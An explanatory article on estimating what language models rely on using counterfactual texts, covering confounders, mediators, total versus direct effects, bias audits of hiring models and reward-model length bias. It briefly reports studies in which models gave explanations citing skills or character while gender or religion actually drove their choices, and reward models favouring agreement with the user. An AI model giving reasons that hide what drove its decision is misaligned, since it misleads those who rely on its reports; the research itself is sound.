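# How imperfect counterfactual data distorts causal estimates of what models rely on

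## Counterfactual examples and what they are used to measure

A counterfactual example is the version of a text that would exist if one property were different. Researchers use such examples to find out what a language model relies on. They run the model on both the original text and the counterfactual, and take the difference in output as the effect of that property.

Suppose a model reads restaurant reviews and predicts a rating from one to five stars. One review reads, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." We can measure the waiter's effect on the predicted rating by editing the review to make the waiter friendly, leaving the lobster and decor alone, and comparing the predictions before and after. Averaging the change over several hundred reviews gives an estimate for the model in general. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) did this in *CEBaB*, using reviews that paid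 workers had edited by hand. Changing bad service to good raised the ratings from BERT, a small language model, by 1.42 stars on average, and changing bad food to good raised them by 1.90.

The reviewer's view of the service is the *target concept* here. A concept is any property of a text that a person can name, such as its sentiment, its length or the gender of the applicant it describes.

### Why not just compare averages?

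There is a cheaper method that needs no edited texts. Sort the reviews into those with good service and those with bad, average the model's ratings in each pile, and subtract:

$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{good}}}\sum_{i:\,C_i=\text{good}} f(x_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n_{\text{bad}}}\sum_{i:\,C_i=\text{bad}} f(x_i)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's output on review $x_i$, $C_i$ is the service described in that review, and the two $n$'s are the numbers of reviews in the two groups.

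The piles differ in more than service. Restaurants with good waiters tend to have good cooks, and diners with a grievance may write longer reviews in a different tone. Any feature that differs between the piles and affects the model's output contributes to the result of the subtraction.

Suppose a model starts every review at one star, adds one star for good service and two for good food, and responds to nothing else. Suppose also that 80% of good-service reviews praise the food, but only 30% of bad-service reviews do. The model's average rating is then 3.6 stars for good-service reviews and 1.6 for bad-service ones, a gap of two stars, although the true effect of service is one star. If the service term were removed from the model, service would have no effect, but the gap would still be one star. Collecting more reviews wouldn't help, because good-service reviews would still praise the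 food more often.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a less obvious version of the problem. If the negative texts in a dataset also have more typos and sloppier formatting, comparing them with the positive texts measures sentiment, spelling and formatting together.

Comparing names across different applications is an easy mistake to make, even in a careful study. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five language models applications that differed only in the applicant's name. In a side test with reworded instructions, the raw averages showed a gap of 0.32 against Black applicants, but in that subset the Black and white names appeared on different applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

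### The text nobody wrote

The restaurant question requires an *intervention*, which means setting the concept to a chosen value from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. The standard notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is $do(C=\text{good})$. An intervention shows how the model would rate reviews if the service had been good, whereas sorting reviews into piles shows how it rates those that happen to report good service.

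Each review then has two *potential outcomes*, the rating with good service and the rating with bad, and the effect is the difference between them. The statistician Jerzy Neyman proposed this idea in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended it to non-randomised data. But the data contain only one of the two outcomes for each review. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and course notes such as *Introduction to causal inference* treat it as a missing-data problem.

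In a drug trial, no one can observe how a treated patient would have fared untreated. With a language model, researchers can run the model on any text to get its output, but they don't have the counterfactual text. If a diner's review describes a rude waiter, for example, they don't have the review the same diner would have written about that evening had the waiter been polite.

To know exactly what that diner would have written, a researcher would need to know the *data-generating process*, the whole chain of causes that produces the texts, from the kitchen and the staff to the diner's mood and habits of phrasing. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody knows this process for real texts. Researchers can still sketch the main causes and ask how each one relates to the target concept.

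The two most important roles are confounder and mediator. A *confounder* influences both the target concept and other features of the text that the model responds to. For example, good restaurant managers hire better waiters and better cooks, so the quality of service and food is correlated in the reviews. A *mediator* lies on the path from the concept to the output. A rude waiter makes the diner angry, the diner writes an angrier review, and the model's rating drops partly because of the angry tone. A counterfactual with a polite waiter should leave the food unchanged, because the waiter's manners don't affect it. But a polite waiter probably would have softened the tone, so whether to soften it in the edited review depends on which effect one wants to measure.

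With these terms the quantity can be written down. The *causal concept effect* of changing a concept $C$ from $c$ to $c'$ is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}_f(c\to c')=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(C=c')\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(C=c)\big]$$

where $X$ is a text from the data-generating process and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all such texts. For one particular text $x$, the *individual causal concept effect* is

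$$\mathrm{ICaCE}_f(x,\,c\to c')=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(C=c'),\,U=u\big]-f(x)$$

The symbol $u$ stands for the circumstances behind that text, such as the particular diner, evening and kitchen. The formula still takes an average because the same circumstances could have led to more than one wording. The average disappears only if every random input is also fixed, including the choice of words. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) does this by fully specifying an artificial process and having a language model write the texts.

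Outside such artificial worlds no one can compute either quantity, so researchers estimate them. They take $n$ original texts $x_i$ with the value $c$, find or make for each an *approximate counterfactual* $\tilde{x}_i$ with the value $c'$, and average the differences:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CaCE}}_f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(\tilde{x}_i)-f(x_i)\big]$$

Each term in the sum estimates one individual effect. This works much better than comparing separate groups of texts, because each text is compared with a version of itself. But the improvement depends entirely on $\tilde{x}_i$ being close to the true counterfactual text, which was never written.

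### Four ways to make a counterfactual, and two ways it goes wrong

People can create counterfactuals by editing the original texts by hand, which is accurate but expensive. Templates and word swaps change a fixed slot in the text, such as the name at the top of a résumé. A language model can rewrite the text with instructions to change one concept and leave the rest alone. In matching, the researcher searches existing texts, instead of changing a text, for one that has the other value of the concept and is otherwise similar, based on metadata or embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar texts close together).

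All four methods can have the same two flaws. One is that something other than the intended feature also changes. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rewrite film reviews so that they would start with a vowel, or stop doing so. In one review, "My girlfriend" became "An ex-girlfriend", which changed the meaning, but the score from the model under test stayed at −5.2. In another review, to which the researchers had added typos, GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Such *off-target changes* distort the estimate only to the extent that the model responds to them, which is hard to tell by reading the pair.

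The other flaw is that the edit changes the target concept only partly. Asked to make a negative film review positive, GPT-4o replaced "worst movie" with "best movie" but left the reviewer's remark about giving it "a 2 instead of a 1". A sentiment model that picks up on the 2 will change its prediction less than it would if the edited review were entirely positive.

### From bicycles to language models

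The term "causal concept effect" comes from work on images. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) imagined a classifier that learns to recognise bicycles from photographs in which bicycles and cars often appear together. Even if the classifier does not use the cars, many explanation tools of the time would have identified "car" as a reason for the answer "bicycle", because they relied on correlations. Goyal and colleagues proposed editing out the cars and checking whether the output changed.

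They then built a case simple enough to check. Each image held a single bar, and a network had to say whether it was horizontal or vertical. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Given enough data, the network learned to use orientation alone. Changing a bar's colour did not change the network's answer, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero. TCAV, a widely used correlation-based method, still gave colour an importance of 1.0. Comparing the network's average answers for red and green bars would have been little better. With equal numbers of both classes, a network that always answers correctly calls 90% of the green bars vertical but only 10% of the red ones, which looks like an 80-point effect of colour.

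Repainting a bar takes one line of code, but changing a single concept in a text is harder. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) judged it still intractable in most cases to generate a text that differed in only one concept, so they altered the model's internal representation of the text instead. Two years later, Gat and colleagues prompted a language model for the counterfactuals and found that this worked very well for explaining other models. Now that counterfactuals are easy to make, much of the recent work is about how far they can be trusted.

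### What depends on these measurements

Bias audits are the oldest use of counterfactual examples. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés they had sent to employers in Boston and Chicago drew 50% more callbacks with white-sounding names than with Black-sounding ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applies the same kind of test to 14 language models, with 24,024 pairs of résumés for each. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, only the white-named applicant got a callback in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named applicant did in 443. All other pairs contribute zero to the average, so the estimated effect is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. Every model in the study from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.0 points in favour of Black names.

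These numbers have legal weight. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to most large US companies, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminate. The design has also spread to medicine, where *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) applies it to six model families.

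Researchers disagree about how firm such findings are. Vohra and Ravikiran covered hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. When the models ranked candidates side by side, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places. This was about twice the largest demographic effect on the same outcome, though the margin of error is too wide to be sure that the difference is real. The way an audit words or arranges its prompts can affect the result even when the names are swapped perfectly.

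Researchers ask similar questions about style in *reward models*. A reward model scores responses, and developers use the scores to train a language model or to select among its outputs, so a quirk in the scoring can affect how the finished system behaves. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists overconfidence, agreement with the user and even redundant whitespace among the features that reward models favour. The best-known suspected bias is length. Reber and colleagues measured its effect in several leading reward models and got much larger figures by comparing averages than by using their rewrite-based method. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the cruder comparison. That conclusion depends on assumptions about how the errors in the rewrites behave, but it suggests how much the choice of method can affect the estimate.

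Some tests in this area don't isolate a concept. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses some pairs that contain a purpose-made rewrite, but for length it also collects existing pairs in which one response is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and people preferred the shorter one. These pairs can show that a reward model scores the longer response higher, contrary to human judgement, but not how much of the score is due to length, because the two responses also differ in other ways.

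The newest use of counterfactual examples is to check whether the reasons a model gives are its real ones. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It picked the woman in 74% of trials. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it picked the 26-year-old, now a man, in only 30%. Its explanations cited skills, character and age, but never gender. For each concept, Matton and colleagues measure how much changing it shifts the model's answers and how often the explanations cite it. They score the explanations as more faithful the more closely these two measures rise and fall together.

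Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automate the search by having one language model propose concepts that might matter and another write the paired versions. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, the model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. Some of the generated pairs were implausible, such as one with a Hindu applicant named Miguel Garcia.

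## Choosing which effect to estimate

As the angry diner's review shows, whether a counterfactual text is correct depends on the question being asked. The analyst therefore has to choose which effect to estimate before making the pairs.

### Total and direct effects

Gat and colleagues give a medical example. A patient writes to an online clinic about a severe cough, a sore throat and a muted sense of taste, and a classifier helps the doctor by estimating how likely various diseases are. In the causal graph (a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects), one disease causes the cough and the muted taste, and another causes the sore throat. A severe cough can also make the throat sore.

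Suppose the doctor wants to know how much the cough affects the classifier's output. The disease behind the cough is a confounder, since it also dulls the sense of taste. A weaker cough would not restore taste, so every counterfactual should leave taste unchanged. The sore throat is a mediator, because the cough can cause it. The *total effect* of the cough is the change in output when the sore throat can change in response to the cough, and the *direct effect* is the change when the sore throat is held fixed.

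Gat and colleagues wrote a prompt for each effect. Both begin, "Generate a counterfactual by making the patient's cough weaker." The direct-effect prompt continues, "Keep the symptom of lack of taste and sore throat fixed." The other fixes only the taste and adds, "Notice that a cough could impact the sore throat." They show two GPT-4 rewrites for each prompt:

| Text | Cough | Throat |
|---|---|---|
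| Original message | severe and persistent | sore, swallowing "a bit painful" |
| Direct effect, both rewrites | mild | same sentences as in the original |
| Total effect, first rewrite | mild | still sore, "though not severely so" |
| Total effect, second rewrite | mild and occasional | "a slight soreness", little pain |

In the first total-effect rewrite, the patient's sore throat hardly improves, and Gat and colleagues count this as GPT-4 ignoring the possible change. But the rewrite could be right for this patient, whose sore throat may come from the other disease. The total effect averages over patients whose throats would improve and patients whose throats would not, so the rewrites need to include both kinds in the right proportion.

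For example, suppose the classifier's probability for a disease falls by 20 percentage points when the cough becomes mild, and by another 10 when the sore throat goes away. Suppose also that a milder cough would prevent the sore throat in 40% of patients. The direct effect is then −20 points and the total effect is −24. If GPT-4 removed the sore throat in half of its rewrites, the estimate would be −25. Gat and colleagues warn that language models may get such proportions wrong, and suggest reweighting the rewrites as a possible solution. Here, the rewrites without a sore throat would get a combined weight of 0.4.

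A *minimal edit*, which changes only the target concept, gives the correct direct effect of −20 but misses four points of the total effect. More careful editing wouldn't recover them, because they come from a change that the editor deliberately left out.

Which effect to estimate depends on what the result is for. An analyst needs the direct effect to find out whether the classifier overreacts to descriptions of coughing, and the total effect to find out how the output would have differed for a patient with a milder cough. Estimating the total effect also requires a causal graph, which usually has to come from someone who knows the field. The two effects are the same if the graph has no arrow from the target concept to any other feature. This is true of CEBaB, the restaurant benchmark, because its four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise) do not influence one another. A method's success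 on CEBaB is therefore little evidence that it can handle mediators.

### Replacing a concept or removing it

An editor can change a restaurant review's description of the waiter from rude to friendly, or delete the description. Gat and colleagues give an example of an edit that deletes the decor from a review, leaving "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." They class this text as a misspecified counterfactual because they were asking about service. It would be the right text for measuring how much the praise of the decor adds to the rating.

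Suppose a model's rating is 0.5 stars higher when a review praises the service, and 1.5 stars lower when it complains about the service, than when it doesn't mention service. Replacing a complaint with praise raises the rating by 2 stars. Deleting the complaint raises it by 1.5, and deleting praise lowers it by 0.5. The replacement effect alone doesn't show that the model reacts more strongly to complaints than to praise.

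The effect of removing a concept is harder to interpret when a model assumes information that the text leaves out. If a reference letter for a nurse never indicates gender, a model may still treat the nurse as a woman. Deleting "she" and "her" from a nurse's letter could then have almost no effect, even if changing them to "he" and "his" would have a large one. An analyst who tested only removal might wrongly conclude that gender doesn't affect the model's output. The same caution applies to CausaLM, the method that alters a model's internal representation, because it trains the model to "forget" a concept rather than giving the concept another value.

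### Which texts to average over

An effect can vary in size from text to text, so its average depends on which texts are included. Reber and colleagues distinguish three averages. The *average treatment effect* (ATE) covers all texts, the *average treatment effect on the treated* (ATT) covers only texts that have the concept, and the *average treatment effect on the untreated* (ATU) covers only texts that lack it. All three compare the model's output when a text has the concept to its output when the text lacks it.

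Suppose good service adds 1.5 stars to a model's rating when the review does not praise the food, but only 0.5 when it does, because the rating is already close to its five-star ceiling. Suppose also that good-service reviews praise the food more often, as in the earlier example:

| Reviews | Food praised (effect 0.5) | Food not praised (effect 1.5) | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with good service | 48 | 12 | 0.7 (ATT) |
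| 40 with bad service | 12 | 28 | 1.2 (ATU) |
| All 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.9 (ATE) |

A restaurant owner with bad reviews who wonders what better waiters would do for the predicted ratings should look at the 1.2. The 0.7 is what the good-service reviews would lose, on average, if the service had been bad. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two,

$$\mathrm{ATE}=p\cdot\mathrm{ATT}+(1-p)\cdot\mathrm{ATU}$$

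where $p$ is the share of texts that have the concept. In a dataset with equal numbers of good-service and bad-service reviews, the ATE would be 0.95 instead of 0.9, although the model is the same.

An analyst can easily estimate one of these averages and report it as another. Rewriting only bad-service reviews into good-service ones gives an estimate of the ATU. Estimating the ATE requires rewriting in both directions and weighting each result by the share of reviews it applies to. Reber and colleagues found that the three averages can differ substantially for real reward models, and they see no general reason to expect the averages to agree.

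### One concept, many wordings

There is more than one way to make the service good. The waiter might be "friendly" or "attentive", or might have "gone out of his way all evening", and a model may respond differently to each. The notation $do(C=\text{good})$ does not distinguish between them.

Statisticians met this problem in medicine. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use surgery as an example. If three surgeons perform the same operation with different skill, "the effect of surgery" on a patient has three possible values. The problem disappears if the choice of surgeon makes no difference to the outcome, an assumption that VanderWeele had named *treatment variation irrelevance* in 2009. For text it reads

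$$f\big(x(c,k)\big)=f\big(x(c,k')\big)\quad\text{for all texts }x,\text{ values }c\text{ and wordings }k,k'$$

where $x(c,k)$ is the version of text $x$ in which the concept has the value $c$ and the wording is $k$. The assumption can hold for one outcome and fail for another. Two ways of praising a waiter might lead to the same predicted star rating but different scores from a reward model.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every counterfactual edit to a prompt is a *compound treatment*, because it changes both the target concept and the words that express it. An analyst can make a patient female by changing "male" to "female" in one line or by changing the pronouns throughout. Either way, the analyst knows exactly which words changed, but not how much of the change in output comes from the patient's gender and how much from the new wording.

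The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán illustrated the wider problem in 2016 by asking whether water kills. During the London cholera epidemic of 1854, the physician John Snow traced deaths to drinking water, but "drinking water" covers many different acts. Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, traces how Hernán makes the question more precise. The final version compares drinking a mouthful of fresh water from the Broad Street pump with drinking only from other pumps. It also specifies a few days around the start of September and no rehydration treatment if diarrhoea begins. Hernán's advice is to keep specifying "until no meaningful vagueness remains". The question "Does positive sentiment raise the reward?" is about as vague as "Does water kill?"

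Yang and colleagues list three remedies from this literature. The simplest is to define the treatment more narrowly, for example as surgery by a particular surgeon. With text, the rewriting instruction largely defines the treatment. Reber and colleagues contrast "Rewrite this response to be more helpful" with a longer version that adds "providing additional relevant information or clarification". The longer instruction is clearer, but it covers a narrower kind of helpfulness, since a response can also become more helpful by leaving out a wrong answer.

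Another remedy is to try several versions of the wording and check whether the effect stays about the same. This is easier with text than in medicine, where the data may not record which surgeon operated. With text, a researcher always has the exact wording and can run the model on as many alternatives as the budget allows.

If the versions do have different effects, one can still estimate a meaningful average over them. VanderWeele and Hernán point out that patients often can't choose their surgeon, and that the best surgeon can't perform every operation. Someone deciding between surgery and radiation may therefore want the average over the surgeons who would actually operate. For text, the corresponding average is

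$$\sum_k p(k)\,\big[f(x(c',k))-f(x)\big]$$

where $p(k)$ is the share of each wording. Suppose "friendly" raises a rating by 0.8 stars and "attentive" by 1.2, and three quarters of diners would write "friendly". The average effect is then 0.9 stars. If a language model makes the counterfactuals and always writes "attentive", the estimate is 1.2. Neither number is wrong in itself, but only the first describes how the model under test would respond to real diners.

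Yang and colleagues try a version of this third remedy, using harmless paraphrases to check whether a targeted edit has more effect than rewording alone. They acknowledge that their tests concern the average effect of the particular wordings used, not the effect of the underlying variable.

Judea Pearl argued in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* that multiple versions of a treatment don't call for a new assumption, because the rule linking potential outcomes to observed ones is a theorem that holds even when the versions have side effects. As Lundberg explains Pearl's framework, a correct causal graph already defines the effect, and any remaining vagueness means that the graph is not precise enough. Hernán had noted that the effect of body weight on mortality depends on whether people reach a given weight through smoking or exercise. Lundberg replies that one could treat smoking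 and exercise as confounders.

An analyst who edits texts has to say which wordings the estimate covers, whichever side of the dispute is right, so the dispute matters less here than it may seem. One side would put the choice of words in the definition of the intervention, and the other would put it in the graph.

### Can helpfulness change while length stays fixed?

Some concepts overlap so much that it is unclear what changing only one of them would mean. If a more helpful answer is one with "additional relevant information", it will usually be longer. An editor can keep the length fixed only by compressing or cutting other content, which makes the answer denser or changes the points it covers. An analyst could reasonably measure the effect of helpfulness with length free to grow, or the effect of fitting more useful content into the same number of words, but these are different effects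 and neither is the effect of helpfulness alone.

Length causes the same problem in the other direction. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o was told to lengthen an answer about the advantages of solid-state drives. It expanded short bullet points into explanations and tidied the formatting, and the reward rose from 0.134 to 0.174. Lengthening the answer with empty phrases would probably have affected the reward differently, so any claim about "length bias" needs to specify what the extra words contain.

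A concept may also not apply to a text at all. Reber and colleagues describe a neutral question, with no clear sentiment to reverse, about whether someone wants to fold clothes to the same size or into perfect squares. GPT-4o rewrote it to be positive and then negative, which produced a question about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". They look for such cases by reading the rewrites, and use only datasets in which the concept consistently makes sense.

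### Can race or gender change alone?

Long before language models, researchers debated whether swapping names, as signals of race, measures the effect of race. Some statisticians hold that there is "no causation without manipulation", so they hesitate to call race or sex a cause. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl rejects that restriction. He considers sex a cause because other variables, such as height and hormone levels, respond to it, whether or not anyone could intervene on it.

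The epidemiologists' debate about body weight is similar. Hernán does not consider "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" a good scientific question. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* counters that such strictness would stop researchers from treating high blood pressure, obesity or being male as causes, even though epidemiology has long studied such states successfully. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* defends the stricter approach, arguing that hypothetical interventions on race are hard to specify, whereas interventions on racism are not, and that the effect of race is unlikely to be what researchers want to know. For a language model, the nearest thing to an intervention on racism would be to change the model itself, for example by retraining it, which can't be done by editing the text.

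In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow treat race as made up of many elements, including skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and social status. A researcher can't change all of them at once, but can often change one element or the cue that signals it. On this view, an audit that changes an applicant's name measures a different effect from one that changes the dialect of the cover letter, so their results can differ without either being wrong.

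In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that race is not a trait that one can switch while everything else about a person stays the same. Social relations and their history make racial categories what they are, so imagining "the same applicant, but of another race" may leave out much of what race means. An experiment that varies applicants' names can show that a signal of race affects decisions, but explaining why the result counts as racial discrimination also requires an account of what race is and why such treatment is wrong.

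Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extended the argument to causal graphs in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020). A graph with arrows from sex to its effects treats sex as separate from them and unchanged if those arrows changed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social category. If they are right, choosing between total and direct effects does not settle how to treat these features, because they are neither mediators nor confounders.

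Suppose an auditor edits an application from a woman who attended a women's college. Changing only her first name to a man's produces an implausible applicant, a man with a degree from a women's college. If the auditor also changes the college, the two applications differ in education, and the model may respond to the new college's reputation. An auditor who regards the college as a mediator can use the first edit to estimate the direct effect of sex, or the second to estimate the total effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think it is a mistake to treat "sex" as something separate that caused her to attend the college.

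James Greiner and Donald Rubin offered a more modest approach in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011). They estimate the effect of a decision-maker's perception of a person's race or sex, rather than the effect of the person's actual race or sex. The treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait, so whatever came before, such as the applicant's schooling, can stay fixed. This approach suits language models well because the text is the model's only information about the applicant, and an auditor can change a name in it.

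The approach gives an audit a clear causal question but limits the answer. A name-swap audit can show that a model treats otherwise identical applications differently, but not that it is fair to women, because a model that ignored first names would pass even if it marked down women's colleges. Kohler-Hausmann's objection still applies to anyone who presents the result as the effect of race or sex as a whole.

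### What to write down before making any pair

The analyst should record these choices before seeing any rewrites. Otherwise it is tempting to call a convenient change a mediator and an inconvenient one an editing error. Here is what the record might contain for a study of the cough classifier and for a hiring audit:

| Decision | Cough classifier | Hiring audit |
|---|---|---|
| Change | severe cough to mild cough | white-sounding name to Black-sounding name |
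| Keep fixed | loss of taste | the rest of the application |
| Leave free | sore throat | nothing |
| Average over | messages that report a severe cough | all applications in the sample, with each name |
| Exclude | messages in which the severity is unclear | applications that state the applicant's race elsewhere |
| Wordings | descriptions of a mild cough, weighted by how often patients use them | 40 names per group, with equal weights |
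| Effect to report | total effect of a milder cough for these patients | effect of the name as a signal of race |

The record also determines what counts as a flaw in a counterfactual. In the cough study, a rewrite in which the throat improves can be a good counterfactual. If the analyst had chosen the direct effect instead, the same improvement would be an off-target change.

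## How flaws in a counterfactual become errors in the estimate

An off-target change matters only if the model responds to it, so it makes sense to measure the damage by how much that change shifts the model's output rather than by how many words it alters.

Write $x_i^*$ for the exact counterfactual of text $x_i$, and $\tilde{x}_i$ for the approximate one. The score on the approximate counterfactual is the score on the exact one plus an error:

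$$f(\tilde{x}_i)=f(x_i^*)+e_i$$

Reber and colleagues define the error of a rewrite in this way, and note that nobody can measure it directly. Averaging over $n$ pairs gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big[f(\tilde{x}_i)-f(x_i)\big]=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big[f(x_i^*)-f(x_i)\big]+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i$$

The first term on the right is the estimate that exact counterfactuals would have given, and the second is the average error. With more pairs, the average error approaches its long-run mean. If that mean isn't zero, collecting more data won't remove it.

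This formula covers rewrites that add the concept. When the original already has the concept and the rewrite removes it, the effect is $f(x_i)-f(\tilde{x}_i)$, so the error counts with a minus sign. For an average over all texts, the bias is

$$\text{bias}=(1-p)\,\bar{e}_{\text{add}}-p\,\bar{e}_{\text{remove}}$$

where $p$ is the share of texts that have the concept, and $\bar{e}_{\text{add}}$ and $\bar{e}_{\text{remove}}$ are the mean errors of the rewrites that add it and remove it.

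### An invented example: the rewriter that fixes typos

Suppose a model adds 0.20 to a text's score for a positive tone and 0.50 for clean spelling, and nothing else affects the score. Half the texts are positive, and 40% of the positive texts and 10% of the negative ones have typos. Tone doesn't affect spelling, so an exact counterfactual would keep the typos. The rewriter changes the tone perfectly but also fixes every typo.

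| Original text | Share of its group | Score of original | Score of rewrite | Measured effect of positive tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, clean | 60% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Positive, typos | 40% | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Negative, clean | 90% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Negative, typos | 10% | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Comparing the originals alone gives 0.50 for the positive texts and 0.45 for the negative ones, an apparent effect of 0.05. The *single-rewrite estimate*, which compares originals with their rewrites, is 0.00 for the positive originals and 0.25 for the negative ones. These average to 0.125, still well below the true effect of 0.20.

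The bias formula gives the same result. Fixing typos adds an error of 0.50 to 40% of the rewrites that remove the positive tone and to 10% of those that add it, so the mean errors are 0.20 and 0.05. With groups of equal size, the bias is half of 0.05 minus half of 0.20, or −0.075.

Three quarters of the pairs in this example are perfect, so an analyst who read a handful of them might see nothing wrong. A confidence interval wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it reflects only the random variation between pairs. With 10,000 pairs, it would run from about 0.12 to 0.13.

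Rewriting halves the bias of the group comparison here, from −0.15 to −0.075, but it doesn't always help. Rewriting only the positive texts would give an estimate of 0.00, which is further from the truth than the 0.05 from comparing groups.

This problem occurred in the film reviews that gained or lost an initial vowel. Reber and colleagues added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, and expected the vowel itself to have almost no effect on the reward. GPT-4o removed the initial vowel from one review but also corrected its spelling, so the pair counted as an effect of −2.0 for starting with a vowel. The single-rewrite estimate fell further below zero as the researchers misspelt a larger share of the words.

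GPT-4o's tendency to fix typos stayed the same throughout, so the increase in bias came from the texts. A rewriter that works well on carefully edited articles may therefore lead to badly biased estimates on forum posts.

### Does the error depend on the direction of the edit?

Now suppose that a quarter of the texts in each group have typos. Fixing them adds 0.125 to the average rewrite, whichever way the tone changes. The single-rewrite estimate is too low for positive originals (0.075) and too high for negative ones (0.325), but with groups of equal size the errors cancel and the average is 0.20.

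That cancellation depends on the mix of positive and negative texts. If 80% of the texts were positive, the average would be 0.125 again. The cancellation also doesn't help someone who wants the effect for only one group. Reber and colleagues' correction, which compares rewrites with rewrites of those rewrites, is meant for cases like this, where the rewriter makes the same off-target changes in both directions.

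Errors that point in opposite directions are harder to deal with. Suppose that making a text positive also improves it in some unrelated way worth 0.10, and making it negative worsens it by the same amount. The estimate is then 0.30 for both groups. Their agreement looks reassuring, but both estimates contain the same 0.10 bias. A second rewrite won't reveal this bias, because it would reverse the unrelated change along with the tone.

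In one rewrite that Reber and colleagues publish, GPT-4o made an answer negative by turning a list of what a criminal justice degree is "able to" do into a list of what it is "unable to" do. The reward dropped from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the answer positive again. In another answer, potatoes and tomatoes went from "popular choices" to "unpopular choices", and the reward fell from 0.109 to 0.090. Both rewrites made the tone more negative, but they also made the answers less accurate or less useful, which a reward model should respond to.

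An error can also occur in only one direction of rewriting. One response asked the user to clarify "task rabbit". When GPT-4o made it positive, it replaced the question with a cheerful explanation of the service, and the reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108. When GPT-4o then made that explanation negative, the result was still an explanation and scored 0.094. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.031, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0.014. Neither number is necessarily the true effect for this response, but the first certainly includes the benefit of answering the question.

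### Edits that only partly change the concept

If a rewrite leaves the target concept unchanged, its score stays the same and it contributes an effect of zero. When 80% of the edits succeed and the rest do nothing, a true effect of 0.20 is estimated as 0.16. Statisticians call this shrinkage *attenuation*. Each failed edit has an error of $e_i=-\tau_i$, where $\tau_i$ is the true effect for that text.

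Dividing 0.16 by 0.8 recovers the true effect of 0.20 only if the edits fail equally often on texts with large and small effects. But strongly worded texts may be both the hardest to rewrite in the opposite tone and the ones for which tone matters most. Suppose the effect of tone is 0.60 in the 20% of texts that are strongly worded and 0.10 in the rest, for an average of 0.20. If the rewriter fails on exactly those strongly worded texts, the estimate is 0.08, and dividing by 0.8 raises it only to 0.10.

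Partial changes, like the one in the "best movie" review that kept its low score, similarly reduce the estimated effect, by an amount that depends on which cues the model uses. A model that relies mainly on adjectives would show nearly the full effect, while one that relies mainly on the stated score would show almost none. The same set of rewrites can therefore make one model seem less sensitive to tone than another even when the two are equally sensitive.

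Attenuation alone can't create an effect where none exists or reverse its sign, so a clear positive estimate is still evidence of a positive effect if there is no other bias. A result near zero is harder to interpret, because the model may not rely on the concept or the edits may have changed the concept too little.

### When the target concept and the other features interact

So far, tone and spelling have contributed separately to the score. In a real model, the effect of one may depend on the other. Suppose a positive tone adds 0.24 to the score of a clean text but only 0.08 to the score of a text with typos. If a quarter of the texts have typos, the average effect is still 0.20. But if a rewriter fixes every typo, comparing the positive and negative versions gives 0.24, because all of them are clean. That estimate is correct for clean texts but not for the analyst's original collection.

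Interaction can also make errors depend on the direction of the edit, even when the rewriter makes the same accidental changes in both directions. For example, fixing typos might add 0.50 to the reward for a negative text but 0.66 for a positive one, because the positive tone also counts for more once the typos are gone. The proof that Reber and colleagues give for their correction excludes this interaction by assuming that the reward is a sum of two parts, one for the features that the rewriter may accidentally change and one for everything else, including the target concept.

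### What random errors do to different measures

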